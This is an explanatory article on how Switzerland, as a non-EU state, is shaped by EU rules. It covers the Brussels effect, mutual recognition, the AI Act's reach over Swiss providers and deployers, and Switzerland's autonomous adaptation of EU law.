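# How small non-EU states govern AI when the EU sets the rules: the Swiss experience

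## What makes EU rules binding or influential outside the EU?

The European Union (EU) makes common rules for a single market of 27 member states, and many of these rules also govern people and companies in countries that have no vote on them. In EU law, any state outside the Union is a third country. The United States, for example, can treat EU rules as one constraint among several. Switzerland is also a third country, but it is a small neighbour that sells about half its exports to the EU, so it has far less choice. Nearly all the countries around it are EU members, and for more than thirty years it has been settling, treaty by treaty and law by law, how much EU law to adopt. The question now arises for artificial intelligence (AI) too.

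The AI Act of 2024, the EU's main law on AI, follows the pattern of European product safety law and imposes stricter duties on riskier systems. It bans a few practices, including some kinds of subliminal manipulation. AI systems count as high-risk either because of their use or because they are a safety part of a regulated product. These systems must meet strict requirements, and their providers must show that they do through a conformity assessment before putting them on sale. For chatbots and generated images, the main duty is to tell people that a machine is involved. Most other systems face few new duties, while general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks, come under separate rules. When the Act was still a draft, Siegmann and Anderljung (2022) estimated in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* that 5 to 15% of the EU's AI market would be high-risk.

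### Four channels

An EU rule can reach a non-EU country in four ways. It may apply directly to foreigners who sell into the EU, companies may find it convenient to apply it everywhere, another state may copy it, or a treaty may require it. These routes differ mainly in who decides, and therefore in who could refuse.

EU rules bind firms outside the EU most plainly when they apply directly. A Swiss firm that sells a machine in Munich has to meet the same requirements as a German firm, and no Swiss authority has to agree. *Whither Territoriality* (2014) treats this as territorial regulation largely in name, since a condition for entering the market also shapes what producers do at home. The legal scholar Joanne Scott has called the method "territorial extension". Some EU laws go beyond the traditional grounds for applying EU law, which are that someone acts in the EU, is present there or has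 the nationality of a member state. According to *The new EU "extraterritoriality"*, the EU has added grounds that cover conduct abroad, most visibly in financial regulation. These laws usually come with "safety valves" against overreach, and it remains unclear whether they fit the principle that a state's jurisdiction follows its territory. The AI Act also binds some providers who have no office in the EU.

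Companies often follow EU rules even in countries that don't require them to. This is the de facto form of what the legal scholar Anu Bradford named the Brussels effect in *The Brussels Effect* (2012). She published a shorter version of the argument as *Exporting Standards* (2014). An exporter has to meet the EU's rules or give up the EU market, which is rarely worth giving up. Once it has a compliant product, a second, laxer version for other countries has to earn back the cost of making it. If it can't, the exporter sells the EU version everywhere.

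According to Bradford, rules spread abroad only under certain conditions. The regulating power needs a large home market, the institutions to write and enforce rules, and a preference for strict ones, because a firm that meets the strictest standard has usually met the others too. The rules must also apply to something that can't move away, such as consumers rather than capital. Lastly, it must be illegal, technically impossible or too expensive for firms to produce to different standards for different markets.

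For AI, Siegmann and Anderljung closely examined that last condition. A developer who wants both a compliant and a non-compliant version may have to split the product early in development and then maintain two sets of technology in parallel. Based on a draft of the law, they expected a de facto effect for medical devices and some systems for managing workers, and a weaker one for credit scoring and government uses, where markets are more regional. A market as small as Switzerland's would probably justify a separate version even less often than most, but evidence is needed to show whether companies really behave this way.

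The de jure Brussels effect occurs when other states copy EU rules into their own law. According to Bradford, it tends to follow the de facto effect, because exporters that already pay to meet EU standards lobby their governments to impose the same cost on competitors that sell only at home. She adds that this often doesn't happen, and that much of world business follows EU rules while other countries' laws stay unchanged. Siegmann and Anderljung add that a government may copy EU law because it thinks the law is good, because it encounters the EU's model in international negotiations, or because the EU rewards imitation, for instance through trade rules. They thought copying was especially likely among states that trade heavily with the EU, since incompatible requirements for high-risk systems would hinder that trade. Switzerland copies a good deal of EU law without any treaty obligation,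 a practice known as autonomous adaptation.

A state can also bind itself by treaty to adopt EU rules or to keep its own rules equivalent to them. Bradford excludes treaties, threats and sanctions from the Brussels effect because the effect requires no negotiation and no pressure from the EU beyond the appeal of its market. *The European Union as a Global Regulatory Power*, a review of her work, also distinguishes the Brussels effect, as a passive process, from the ways the EU actively extends its rules abroad.

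A non-EU government can decline to copy an EU law or sign a treaty, but it cannot veto the conditions for selling into the EU or a company's decision to build one product for everybody. Bradford concludes that foreign governments are "passive spectators", since responding with even stricter rules would only take them further from what they wanted. In her view, the real limits on the EU's reach come from disagreements inside it. Her argument is persuasive about the content of the rules, but less useful for understanding whether the EU will accept Swiss proof that a product or legal system meets them, a question that takes up much of Swiss policy.

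### Recognition

EU recognition means that the EU accepts something done under another country's law as good enough for its own purposes. The Swiss-EU mutual recognition agreement (MRA) lets manufacturers in the sectors it covers use one conformity assessment for both markets. In an adequacy decision, the European Commission, the EU's executive, finds that a non-EU country protects personal data well enough for the data to flow there freely.

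Switzerland can copy an EU law word for word on its own, but it needs the EU's agreement to have that law recognised. The mutual recognition agreement (MRA) between Switzerland and the EU shows how this works. *MRA Switzerland*, a page by the Swiss State Secretariat for Economic Affairs (SECO), explains that an annex lists the Swiss and EU provisions that count for each product sector, and that a Joint Committee with one representative from each side can change the annexes only by joint decision. If the EU replaces a listed law and Switzerland promptly copies the new one, the two legal systems match again, but the annex does not change until the EU agrees. This happened with medical devices in 2021.

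For hot water boilers and prepackaged goods, Swiss and EU law are not equivalent, so a Swiss exporter has to meet EU rules, but a Swiss body recognised under the agreement may still do the testing. In nearly all the other sectors, the arrangement is based on equivalent law, which gives Switzerland a strong reason to keep copying EU law. SECO estimates that the agreement covers about two thirds of the trade in industrial products between Switzerland and the EU.

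### Ways of being tied to the EU

A state's relationship with the EU determines how much of this it can settle in advance. Broadly, the more EU law a state binds itself to adopt, the more access it gets to the EU market, but its say over that law grows much more slowly.

The closest tie to the EU short of membership is the European Economic Area (EEA), through which Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein take part in the single market and adopt its laws. Their companies trade on nearly the same terms as companies inside the EU, and a separate supervisory authority and court monitor the three states' compliance. These states also belong to the European Free Trade Association (EFTA), whose fourth member, Switzerland, is not in the EEA. In return for adopting the rules, the three states take part in what is called decision shaping. Their experts sit in the Commission's expert groups and committees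 without a vote (EFTA, 2025). They also send national experts on secondment, and their governments submit joint comments on proposed laws. They are the only non-EU states that regularly take part in the EU agencies governing the single market, again without a vote, and *Third State participation in EU agencies* describes this as an exchange for accepting that agency decisions are binding. All this happens before the EU adopts a law, and EFTA's *Decision shaping* states that the three states have little influence on the decision itself.

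Switzerland has sectoral treaties with the EU, which open the market only in the fields they name. In other fields, Swiss exporters have the same access as exporters from any other third country. Swiss officials have an equal voice in the joint committees that run the treaties but no regular seat in the single-market agencies, so they have to follow many subjects from outside. *Economic affairs, trade and digitalisation*, from the Mission of Switzerland to the EU, describes an interdepartmental federal group that monitors EU digital policy and its effects on Switzerland.

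A candidate for EU membership, such as Serbia, aligns its law with EU law in all areas while gaining access to the EU market in stages. It has no vote on EU rules during this period, which can last many years, but candidacy is the only one of these relationships designed to lead to a vote.

A free trade agreement alone lowers tariffs and leaves a state free to write its own product law for its domestic market. Its exporters still have to meet EU rules, generally with proof the EU accepts, and the state has no formal role in making those rules. Switzerland has had such an agreement since 1972, and the later treaties build on it.

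### Switzerland's place

Swiss voters narrowly rejected EEA membership on 6 December 1992. The government had supported joining, which would have given the country near-full access to the single market. Approval needed a majority of both the voters and the cantons, the states that make up the Swiss federation. Hansard (1992), the record of the British parliament, gives the result as 50.3% against, with sixteen cantons against and seven for. (Six of the 26 cantons count for half in such votes, so the total is 23.) Turnout was above 78%. The country split along its language border. Le News' *Switzerland withdraws its application for EU membership* (2016) puts the Yes vote at 80.0% in Neuchâtel and 78.1% in Geneva, both French-speaking, while nearly all the cantons outside French-speaking Switzerland voted No. The winning side, led by Christoph Blocher of the Swiss People's Party, presented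 the result as a matter of sovereignty, according to an article marking the vote's 25th anniversary by Swissinfo, the international service of the Swiss public broadcaster.

Five weeks later the government announced that it would not open membership talks until further notice, according to the official chronology of the FDFA, the Swiss foreign ministry. Switzerland then turned to bilateral agreements with the EU, and a first package of seven, including the MRA, came into force in 2002. In June 2016 Switzerland withdrew its old application for EU membership, so it isn't a candidate either.

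Switzerland has remained heavily dependent on trade with the EU since the EEA vote, although the EU's share of its exports has fallen somewhat. In 2024 the EU took 51% of Swiss goods exports and supplied 71% of imports, according to the FDFA's *Trade between Switzerland and the EU* (2026). Two-way trade came to 302 billion Swiss francs, or 60% of the Swiss total. For chemicals and pharmaceuticals, the EU's share was 53% of exports and 78% of imports. Swissinfo's *Swiss-EU economic relations in eight charts* puts the EU's share of total exports lower, at 47%, down from 60% in 1993. The FDFA leaves out gold bars and other volatile goods, which may explain the gap.

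Trade with Switzerland matters to the EU as well, though much less. In 2025 the EU sold Switzerland goods worth €219.5 billion, according to Eurostat figures in Cyprus Mail's *EU trade surplus narrows to €128 billion in 2025* (2026). The Austrian Federal Economic Chamber (WKO, 2026) noted that Switzerland had overtaken China as the EU's third-largest export market. These sales made up 8.3% of the EU's exports, but that figure excludes trade between member states, so Switzerland's share of everything they export is smaller.

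Any change in Switzerland's relationship with the EU has to pass through Swiss institutions that give many people a chance to stop it. The Federal Council, a government of seven ministers elected by parliament, negotiates treaties and proposes laws. Parliament has two chambers with equal powers: the National Council, which represents the population, and the Council of States, which represents the cantons. Voters can then decide through two kinds of referendum, described in Le News' *Swiss parliament split over how to put EU deals to a vote* (2026). An optional referendum takes place if 50,000 voters or eight cantons ask for it within 100 days of a measure's official publication, and a simple majority of the national vote decides it. A mandatory referendum takes place automatically, and constitutional amendments need a majority of both voters and cantons. Citizens can also propose a constitutional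 amendment and force a vote on it by collecting signatures. In June 2026 voters rejected one such proposal, to cap the population at ten million, which would have put free movement with the EU at risk. Romy and Pisani wrote in *Swiss vote eases pressure, but EU agreements remain uncertain* (2026) that the result eased the pressure but did not settle relations with Brussels.

The next test is the Swiss-EU package, a set of agreements signed on 2 March 2026 that updates the MRA and adds rules on adopting EU law and settling disputes. The Council of States backed it in principle by 29 votes to 15, according to Swissinfo's *Swiss Senate gives clear backing to EU treaty package* (2026). It then favoured requiring the approval of both voters and cantons, according to Swissinfo's *Swiss Senate wants people and cantons to vote on EU deal* (2026). The National Council has set aside six days for the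 package in a session running to 18 December 2026. Le News reported that two of its committees disagree, with one voting 14 to 11 for a mandatory referendum and the other 15 to 10 for an optional one. The choice could decide the outcome, because only a mandatory referendum requires a majority of cantons as well as voters. In 1992, a swing of less than half a percentage point would have given the EEA a majority of voters, but the cantons would almost certainly still have blocked it.

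## When does the EU AI Act apply to someone in Switzerland?

Whether the AI Act applies to a person or company in Switzerland depends on what they do with AI, and very little on where their head office is. It applies if they supply an AI system or general-purpose model in the EU, use AI there in their work, or run a system in Switzerland and someone uses the results in the EU. Private use is exempt, and so are systems and models that exist solely for scientific research.

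Most of the duties fall on providers and deployers. A provider develops a system or model, or has it developed, and supplies it under its own name, for money or for free. A deployer uses a system at work. A start-up in Lausanne that makes a diagnostic tool is a provider, and the hospital that buys the tool is a deployer. A company that builds a tool for its own staff is both.

### Supplying or using AI in the EU

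Article 2, which defines the Act's scope, first covers providers who place AI systems or models on the EU market or put systems into service there, wherever the providers are established (activeMind.legal, *Article 2*). Placing something on the market means supplying it in the EU for the first time as part of a commercial activity, and even a free product can count. Putting a system into service means supplying it directly to its first user or using it oneself. So a Zurich firm that sells a customer in Lyon an online subscription to its AI system is covered, even if it has no office, server or employee in the EU. A Swiss manufacturer that sells products containing AI under its own name in the EU is covered too.

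Commission guidelines from July 2025 give examples of placing a general-purpose model on the market, such as offering it for download from a public repository, through a cloud service, or through an interface that other companies' software can call. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the draft and final guidelines, notes that the final version expressly ties every example to the EU market. A Swiss company that offers its model only to Swiss customers therefore has no duties under this rule. If a developer clearly rules out distribution and use in the EU, but another company builds the model into a product for the EU anyway, the guidelines treat the other company as the model's provider.

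Article 2 also covers deployers established or located in the EU. If a Swiss bank buys one hiring tool for the whole group, its Frankfurt branch has a deployer's duties when it uses the tool. If the tool is a high-risk system, the branch must follow the provider's instructions, put competent people in charge of oversight, keep the system's logs for at least six months, and tell staff and applicants that it is using the system on them.

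### When only the output reaches the EU

The most unusual rule in Article 2 applies the Act to providers and deployers in non-EU countries "where the output produced by the AI system is used in the Union". In *The Long-Arm Statute of the AI-Act and What to Do With It*, Bartylla considers this rule novel and far-reaching, but sees the other main grounds for applying the Act as ordinary product safety law. "Long-arm statute" is an American term for a law that lets a court hear cases against defendants outside its own state.

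Recital 22, part of the Act's preamble, describes the problem the rule is meant to solve. An EU company hires a contractor abroad for a task that involves a high-risk system. The contractor receives data from the EU, runs the system in its own country and sends back the result. The system never enters the EU, so without the rule a German insurer could avoid the Act by having a contractor in Zurich score its customers.

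The wording of Article 2 covers much more than that case. If a Swiss consultant uses AI to help write a market study for a client in Bern, and the client forwards it to a subsidiary in Paris, the output is used in the EU under a literal reading. The recital covers only output that is "intended to be used" in the EU. Freshfields, another law firm, also describes the rule in terms of intention. Recitals help courts interpret a law but can't override its articles, so the question is open. The narrower reading seems more plausible, because the literal one would bring a firm under the Act for something its customer did later without telling it.

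It is also unclear which duties apply to companies that come under the Act only through their output. Freshfields assigns them a deployer's duties, but Article 2 also mentions providers. The provider of a high-risk system must fulfil most of its duties, including the conformity assessment and registration, before the system goes on the EU market or into service there. If neither happens, it is hard to say when a Swiss provider should have fulfilled them. The output rule doesn't cover general-purpose models, as Bartylla points out, but it does cover systems that companies build on them.

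European Commission guidance has settled little of this. Freshfields expected clarification in February 2025, but the guidelines the Commission issued that month mainly covered prohibited practices and the definition of an AI system. The Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) deal only with whether a system is high-risk. They are also not binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

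The draft still matters to Swiss suppliers because it ties high-risk status to the purpose a provider gives its system in manuals, advertising and contracts. If a provider markets a system as suitable for almost anything and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses, the system is high-risk. A line in the terms of service is not enough to exclude them. If a Swiss firm sells a general office assistant in Germany and its brochure shows the assistant ranking job applicants, the firm will have trouble arguing that it never meant the product for hiring.

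### What a Swiss provider has to do

A Swiss provider of a high-risk system has the same duties as a German one and also needs a representative in the EU. The provider must manage risks throughout the system's life, check its data for quality and bias, build in logging and human oversight, and test for accuracy and security. It must record all this in a technical file and keep the file for ten years.

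The next step is the conformity assessment. For most high-risk uses, including hiring and credit scoring, the provider carries it out itself. Biometric systems need an outside assessor, called a notified body, if the provider hasn't fully applied harmonised standards. AI in regulated products follows the procedure for the product, which may also involve a notified body. Whether the EU would accept a Swiss body's assessment therefore matters for medical devices but not for hiring software. After the assessment, the provider signs a declaration of conformity, adds the CE mark (the sign that a product meets EU requirements) and, for most of the listed high-risk uses, registers itself and the system in an EU database.

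Before selling a high-risk system in the EU, a non-EU provider must appoint, in writing, an authorised representative based in the EU. The representative checks that the declaration of conformity and technical file exist, keeps them available for the authorities and answers the authorities' questions. If the representative has reason to think the provider is breaking the law, it must end the arrangement and tell the authorities.

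Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act High-Risk Deadline Extended to 2027*, reports a Commission estimate of €23,850 to €40,400 in extra compliance costs per system for certain high-risk systems. A large vendor can spread that over thousands of customers, but a small Swiss vendor may have only a handful of customers in the EU. The Swiss vendor also has to pay for an EU representative, which its German competitors don't need.

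Providers of general-purpose models have separate duties. They must write technical documentation for the AI Office, the Commission department that supervises such models, and give information to companies that build on their models. They must also have a policy for complying with EU copyright law and publish a summary of their training data. Non-EU providers of these models, too, must appoint a representative. Open-source models are exempt from the documentation duties and the need for a representative, unless they are powerful enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk. The Act presumes such risk when training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations.

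Fines for prohibited practices can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For most other breaches, including those by providers of general-purpose models, the ceiling is €15 million or 3%. Giving authorities misleading information about a system can bring a fine of up to €7.5 million or 1%. Where national authorities set the fine, the ceiling for small and medium-sized companies is the lower of the two amounts.

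### The missing standards

The Act's requirements for high-risk systems are broad. For example, a provider has to achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy, but the Act doesn't set a number. Harmonised standards are supposed to turn these requirements into technical instructions. If a provider follows a standard that the EU has cited in its Official Journal, authorities presume that the system meets the requirements the standard covers. Standards are voluntary, but a provider that doesn't follow them has to work out its own way of complying and defend it.

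Standards for AI are well behind schedule. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026, the Commission asked the standards organisations CEN and CENELEC in May 2023 to deliver them by April 2025. They missed that deadline and a second one in August 2025. The first standard, on quality management for AI providers, came out in October 2026, while the rest were still in development. A published standard gives a presumption of conformity only once it appears in the Official Journal.

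By October 2026, the Commission had not requested standards for general-purpose models. It instead points providers to a voluntary code of practice, which can help them show compliance but gives no presumption of conformity.

### The dates now in force

The delay in the standards was a main reason for changing the timetable. On 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the high-risk rules in the Digital Omnibus package. Under its proposal, the new dates would depend on when standards and other support were ready, with a final deadline in case they never were. Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, chose fixed dates instead. They voted on 16 and 29 June 2026, according to the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) dates the law's publication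 in the Official Journal to 24 July and its entry into force to 27 July. Under the original timetable, most of the high-risk rules would have applied six days later.

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Original prohibitions, definitions and rules on AI literacy |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for new general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Most remaining rules, including transparency duties, and the Commission's power to fine model providers |
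| 2 December 2026 | New bans on AI that makes sexual images of real people without consent or child sexual abuse material; marking of AI-generated content by systems that were on the market before August 2026 |
| 2 August 2027 | Duties for general-purpose models that were on the market before August 2025 |
| 2 December 2027 | Rules for systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as hiring |
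| 2 August 2028 | Rules for systems that are high-risk because they are part of a regulated product |

The new dates also extend an exemption for older systems. If a high-risk system is on the EU market before the rules for it apply, its provider can keep selling the same model without meeting them until the design changes significantly. The exemption depends on when the first unit of that model reached the EU market, so a firm that makes its first EU sale in 2028 does not qualify, even if it has sold the model in Switzerland for ten years. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. The European Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions* gives an earlier cut-off, 2 August 2026, which the Omnibus has replaced.

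Switzerland exports a lot of machinery, and the Omnibus changed the rules for that sector too. AI that serves as a safety part in a machine would have come under both the AI Act and the EU's machinery law. Now only a few articles of the AI Act apply to it directly. The Commission has to write requirements equivalent to the AI Act's into the machinery law, to apply by 2 August 2028. The Omnibus also narrowed the definition of a safety part to exclude AI used only for convenience, performance or quality control, unless its failure would endanger health or safety.

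### Enforcement across the border

Article 271 of the Swiss Criminal Code makes it an offence to carry out official acts for a foreign state on Swiss territory without permission, so EU inspectors would need permission to inspect an office in Zurich. The Omnibus gives the AI Office new powers over some systems, including inspections and daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover, but it can oblige only authorities in the member states to help.

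EU authorities can enforce an order about the EU market without Swiss help. A national authority can tell a provider to fix or withdraw a system and, if the provider doesn't respond, ban it from the national market. If the system presents a risk, other member states ban it too unless one of them or the Commission objects, normally within three months. A missing representative or registration can also lead to a ban. Importers, distributors, representatives and business customers in the EU have their own duties and can be fined, so they have good reason to drop a supplier that ignores an order.

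Collecting a fine from a Swiss firm is harder. Switzerland and the EU states enforce each other's court judgments under the Lugano Convention, but the convention covers civil and commercial matters, not administrative ones. Without another treaty, an authority would have to look for assets inside the EU, such as a bank account or money that customers owe the firm.

The case of Clearview AI, an American facial recognition company, suggests how enforcement against a company outside the EU might go. The Dutch data protection authority fined it €30.5 million in September 2024 under EU data protection law. Clearview replied that it had no place of business or customers in the EU and that the decision was unenforceable. A Swiss firm that sells into the EU is in a weaker position because it could lose its customers there.

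For general-purpose models, much of the enforcement so far has been informal. CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act* describes a policy of holding technical discussions with companies first and using formal powers if those fail. In November 2026 the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. Both companies are American but have large businesses in the EU, so their cooperation is weak evidence of how a firm with no presence there would behave.

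### Three Swiss cases

A Zurich firm that sells recruitment software to a German client supplies the system in the EU, so it is a provider under Article 2. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists CV-sorting software as an example of a high-risk use. There are exceptions for systems that do only narrow or preparatory tasks, but not for systems that profile people. Software that scores applicants on their personal characteristics normally counts as profiling.

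If the firm first puts the software on the EU market after 2 December 2027, it needs a technical file, its own conformity assessment, the CE mark, registration and an EU representative. If it does so earlier, it can keep selling the same version without these until it changes the design significantly, which may not take long for software that gets regular updates. The prohibitions apply in either case, so the software can't, for example, assess candidates' emotions from their faces in video interviews.

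The German client has its own duties as a deployer. If it adapts a general office tool from Zurich for hiring, it may itself become the provider of a high-risk system. If the Zurich firm instead keeps the software in Switzerland and sends the client only a ranked list of candidates, the firm would fall under the output rule. Recital 22 describes almost exactly this situation.

**A Swiss employer screens only Swiss applicants with a tool made in the EU.** The employer has no duties under the Act, because it isn't established in the EU and uses the tool's output in Switzerland. Where the tool was made doesn't matter. If the maker also sells the tool in the EU, the employer will probably get a product built to EU requirements, but the Act doesn't require the employer to follow the instructions or inform applicants.

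Where the EU AI Act does not apply, Swiss law does. In *Rechtliche Basisanalyse im Rahmen der Auslegeordnung zu den Regulierungsansätzen* (2024), Switzerland's Federal Office of Justice (Bundesamt für Justiz) concluded that existing Swiss law applies fully to AI, but saw a need for additions, including on transparency.

The answer changes if the employer uses the tool to fill a job at its Austrian branch, since the branch would then be using the output in the EU. The answer is less clear if an applicant for a job in Basel lives in Germany. Such cases are common, since about 400,000 people commute to Switzerland from neighbouring countries. The employer still uses the ranking in Basel, which suggests that the Act doesn't apply. But one stated aim of the output rule is to protect people located in the EU, and a court could give this aim more weight and decide differently.

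**Anyone, including people in the EU, can download Apertus, a language model from Swiss public institutions.** ETH Zurich, EPFL and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre released it in September 2025, in versions with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Its open-source licence has no territorial limits.

The research exemption almost certainly doesn't apply, because the developers also offered the model to companies and the public. It is less clear whether universities that give a model away are engaged in a commercial activity, which the definition of placing on the market requires. Under EU product guidance, non-profit bodies may be, depending on the circumstances. Despite this doubt, the developers announced that they had taken the Act's transparency duties into account, and they published a summary of the training data for that purpose.

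If the Act does apply, the developers' obligations depend on how much computation was used to train the model. A common estimate is six operations per parameter for each token, or piece of text, in the training data. The larger version of Apertus has 70 billion parameters and was trained on about 15 trillion tokens, so its training took roughly 6 × 70 billion × 15 trillion operations, or 6.3 × 10²⁴. That is well above the 10²³ the Commission uses as a guide for recognising a general-purpose model, but below the 10²⁵ threshold for presuming systemic risk.

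As an open-source model below that threshold, Apertus needs neither an EU representative nor the full documentation. Its developers would still need the summary of training data and the copyright policy from the day of release, because only models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. EU law lets rights holders reserve their works from text and data mining, and according to the Act's preamble, a provider's copyright policy should respect this wherever the model was trained, including in Switzerland. The developers trained Apertus in Switzerland, but they excluded websites that had opted out of data collection.

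Companies in the EU that build on Apertus have their own duties. Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that retrains a model becomes the provider of the changed version only if the retraining uses more than about a third as much computation as the original training, which few would do with Apertus. But a German company that turns Apertus into a hiring tool and sells it is the provider of a high-risk system and has to carry out the conformity assessment itself.

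## How does Switzerland follow EU law without being obliged to?

Switzerland follows EU law through autonomous adaptation, or *autonomer Nachvollzug* in German. The legal scholar Epiney explains that it is called autonomous because copying EU law is legally Switzerland's own decision, though the reasons for it are mostly economic. Some scholars apply the term to any Swiss law that resembles EU law without a treaty behind it. Others, including the Swiss Supreme Court, reserve it for laws that parliament wanted to be compatible with EU law. The narrower definition excludes the Swiss Internal Market Act, whose drafters borrowed from EU law to open up trade between the cantons, not to make Swiss law compatible with EU law.

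### How the practice grew

The policy officially began in 1988, when the European Community, which later became the EU, was building its single market. In a report on European integration, the Swiss government proposed making Swiss law as compatible as possible with Community law, but only in fields that reach across borders, such as product rules. It also began to check its bills for compatibility. According to Oesch's *Die Europäisierung des schweizerischen Rechts*, compatibility has been a maxim of every federal lawmaking procedure since then.

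The government presents the results of the check in the "Europe chapter" of the explanatory report it sends to parliament with each bill. There it compares the bill with EU law in force at the time. The Parliament Act of 2002 made this comparison mandatory for all bills, including those with no cross-border aspect. Officials must examine whether a bill is compatible with EU law, but neither they nor parliament have to make it compatible.

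If voters had accepted the EEA in 1992, a treaty would have made most of this copying unnecessary. After they rejected it, the government revived bills it had prepared for membership and presented them as a purely Swiss programme called Swisslex. According to Jenni (2013), in *Direkte und indirekte Europäisierung der schweizerischen Bundesgesetzgebung*, Switzerland put 27 of them into force on its own between 1993 and 1995. They covered consumer protection, labour law and intellectual property, well beyond the cross-border fields of 1988. By 1999 the government could report, referring mainly to economic law, that it and parliament adopted measures incompatible with EU law only in exceptional cases.

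In its 2006 report on Europe, the Swiss government was more cautious, saying that it would now copy EU law only where Swiss economic interests justified or required this, and that it preferred to align laws through agreements with the EU. Switzerland continued to copy EU law anyway. In May 2021 the government abandoned a draft framework agreement with the EU that would have covered several of the bilateral treaties. Frommelt and Gstöhl report in *Switzerland's relations with the European Union* that it then launched a review of the Swiss laws that implement those treaties, to remove inconsistencies with EU law.

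### Full copies, partial copies and departures

A full copy aligns a Swiss act completely with the relevant EU law. In a partial copy, parliament adopts some EU provisions and omits or changes others. The Swiss media sometimes call this a "Swiss finish".

When Parliament revised the Patent Act in 2006, it copied most of the EU's provisions but kept a different rule on imports. Inside the EU, a patent holder who has sold a product in one member state can't use the patent to stop a buyer from reselling it in another. Under the Swiss rule, only a sale in Switzerland had this effect, so a patent holder could still block imports of goods it had sold more cheaply in Germany. It would have lost this power if Parliament had copied the EU's rule as well.

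Legislators can also aim for the same result as EU law in their own words. In financial-market law, the EU assesses whether a foreign country's rules and supervision are equivalent to its own, and equivalence doesn't require identical text. Schaeren and Jutzi (2021) describe how Switzerland has systematically aligned its law in this field for years, aiming for access to the EU market.

Switzerland deliberately departs from EU law in some fields, for example by keeping lower rates of value added tax. According to *The Effect of European Integration on Swiss Energy Policy and Governance*, Switzerland has neither an energy treaty with the EU nor equivalent laws of its own, although Switzerland and the EU are highly interdependent in energy.

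Many differences, though, are unintended. Swiss legislators usually copy an EU law as it stands at the time and don't systematically follow later changes, so the Swiss version can become incompatible when the EU amends the original. Parliament passed the Product Liability Act in 1993 to match an EU directive (a law that member states have to write into their own legislation). When the EU amended the directive in 1999, Switzerland took ten years to catch up.

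Courts can narrow or widen the gap between Swiss and EU law. In 2003 the Swiss Supreme Court interpreted a provision that parliament had copied from EU law, on what happens to employees when a business changes hands. The court held that when the meaning of such a provision is in doubt, judges should read it in line with EU law and consider how that law later develops, as far as Swiss methods of interpretation allow.

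In 2011 the same court declined to follow EU law in a case involving Swisscom, the country's largest telecoms company. The competition authority had fined Swisscom for imposing unfair prices, under a clause of the Cartel Act that closely follows the wording of the EU treaties. But the court decided that parliament had not meant to implement EU law, partly because other provisions of the Act differ from EU law, and it interpreted the clause independently. Swiss and EU courts can therefore apply different rules to a company even when the wording is almost the same.

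### How much Swiss law follows EU law

Switzerland has no official count of its laws that were influenced by the EU. In 2006 a member of parliament proposed that the government systematically identify them, but the government dismissed the idea and admitted that it had no such information, according to *So close, yet so far?* (Gava and Varone, 2012). Political scientists and lawyers have made their own counts, and the percentages depend heavily on what they treat as EU influence.

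Jenni covered all federal acts that were in force for at least a year between 1990 and 2010. For each new act and revision, the team used the Europe chapter or a parliamentary committee's report to judge how well the change matched EU law at the time. Besides full and partial copies, the team had a category for "compatible" revisions, which left an act as compatible with EU law as it had been before. Jenni compared the results with those of Ali Arbia, who had graded the degree of EU influence on each law in a random sample.

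| Count | What counts as EU influence | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Jenni, 1990–2010 | Full copies only | Just under 10% of changes to federal acts |
| Jenni, 1990–2010 | Full copies, partial copies and compatible revisions | About a third of changes to federal acts |
| Arbia, 1996–2005 | High degree of influence only | 8.1% of sampled laws |
| Arbia, 1996–2005 | High or medium degree of influence | About 48% of sampled laws |

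The broader of Jenni's two figures needs careful interpretation because compatible revisions make up a large part of it. In *Switzerland's Differentiated European Integration* (2016), Jenni tried to explain statistically which kinds of change occur where, but could not distinguish compatible revisions from those unrelated to EU law. Without compatible revisions, the figure falls to less than a fifth of all changes, since partial copies were rarer than full ones. This lower figure is probably the better measure of active copying. Some compatible revisions may still reflect EU influence, if legislators dropped ideas that would have conflicted with EU law, but nobody can count those dropped ideas.

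It is also hard to say how much of the alignment was voluntary. In Jenni's 2013 article, a quarter of the EU-related changes implemented a treaty, and the rest were autonomous. Gava and Varone had also put the treaty share at a quarter, while Emilie Kohler, who studied the years 2004 to 2007, put it at a fifth. But Jenni (2014), in *Europeanization of Swiss Law‐Making*, attributed about half of the EU-related changes to treaties over the same twenty years as the 2013 article, a figure that covers negotiations as well as implementation.

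Swiss rules on lorries illustrate the problem. Switzerland limited lorries to 28 tonnes, but the EU would not conclude a land transport agreement unless Switzerland accepted the EU's 40-tonne limit. After hard negotiations, Switzerland gave way. Changes made to get an agreement count as autonomous if the test is whether a treaty already required them, though this one was hardly voluntary.

Parliament often passes a general federal act and leaves the details to the government, which copies the EU rules in an ordinance. Jenni had to leave ordinances out because the government checks their compatibility with EU law but doesn't publish the results. Gava and Varone (2014), in *The EU's Footprint in Swiss Policy Change*, extended their earlier work to ordinances for the years 1999 to 2012. They examined whether the EU influenced ordinances more than acts, whether that influence came through treaties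 or voluntary copying, and how it varied between policy fields. Legislators follow no fixed formula when they copy EU rules, so counting references to the EU through a quick search can miss copied provisions that don't mention it and include mentions that have little to do with the content of the law.

In the 1990s, two thirds of Switzerland's voluntary copies of EU law were full copies, but partial copies became more common after 2000. For example, Parliament fully aligned the Customs Act and the act on technical barriers to trade with EU law in the 1990s, but only partially aligned them in later revisions. Over the same period, the treaties increasingly shaped Swiss legislation.

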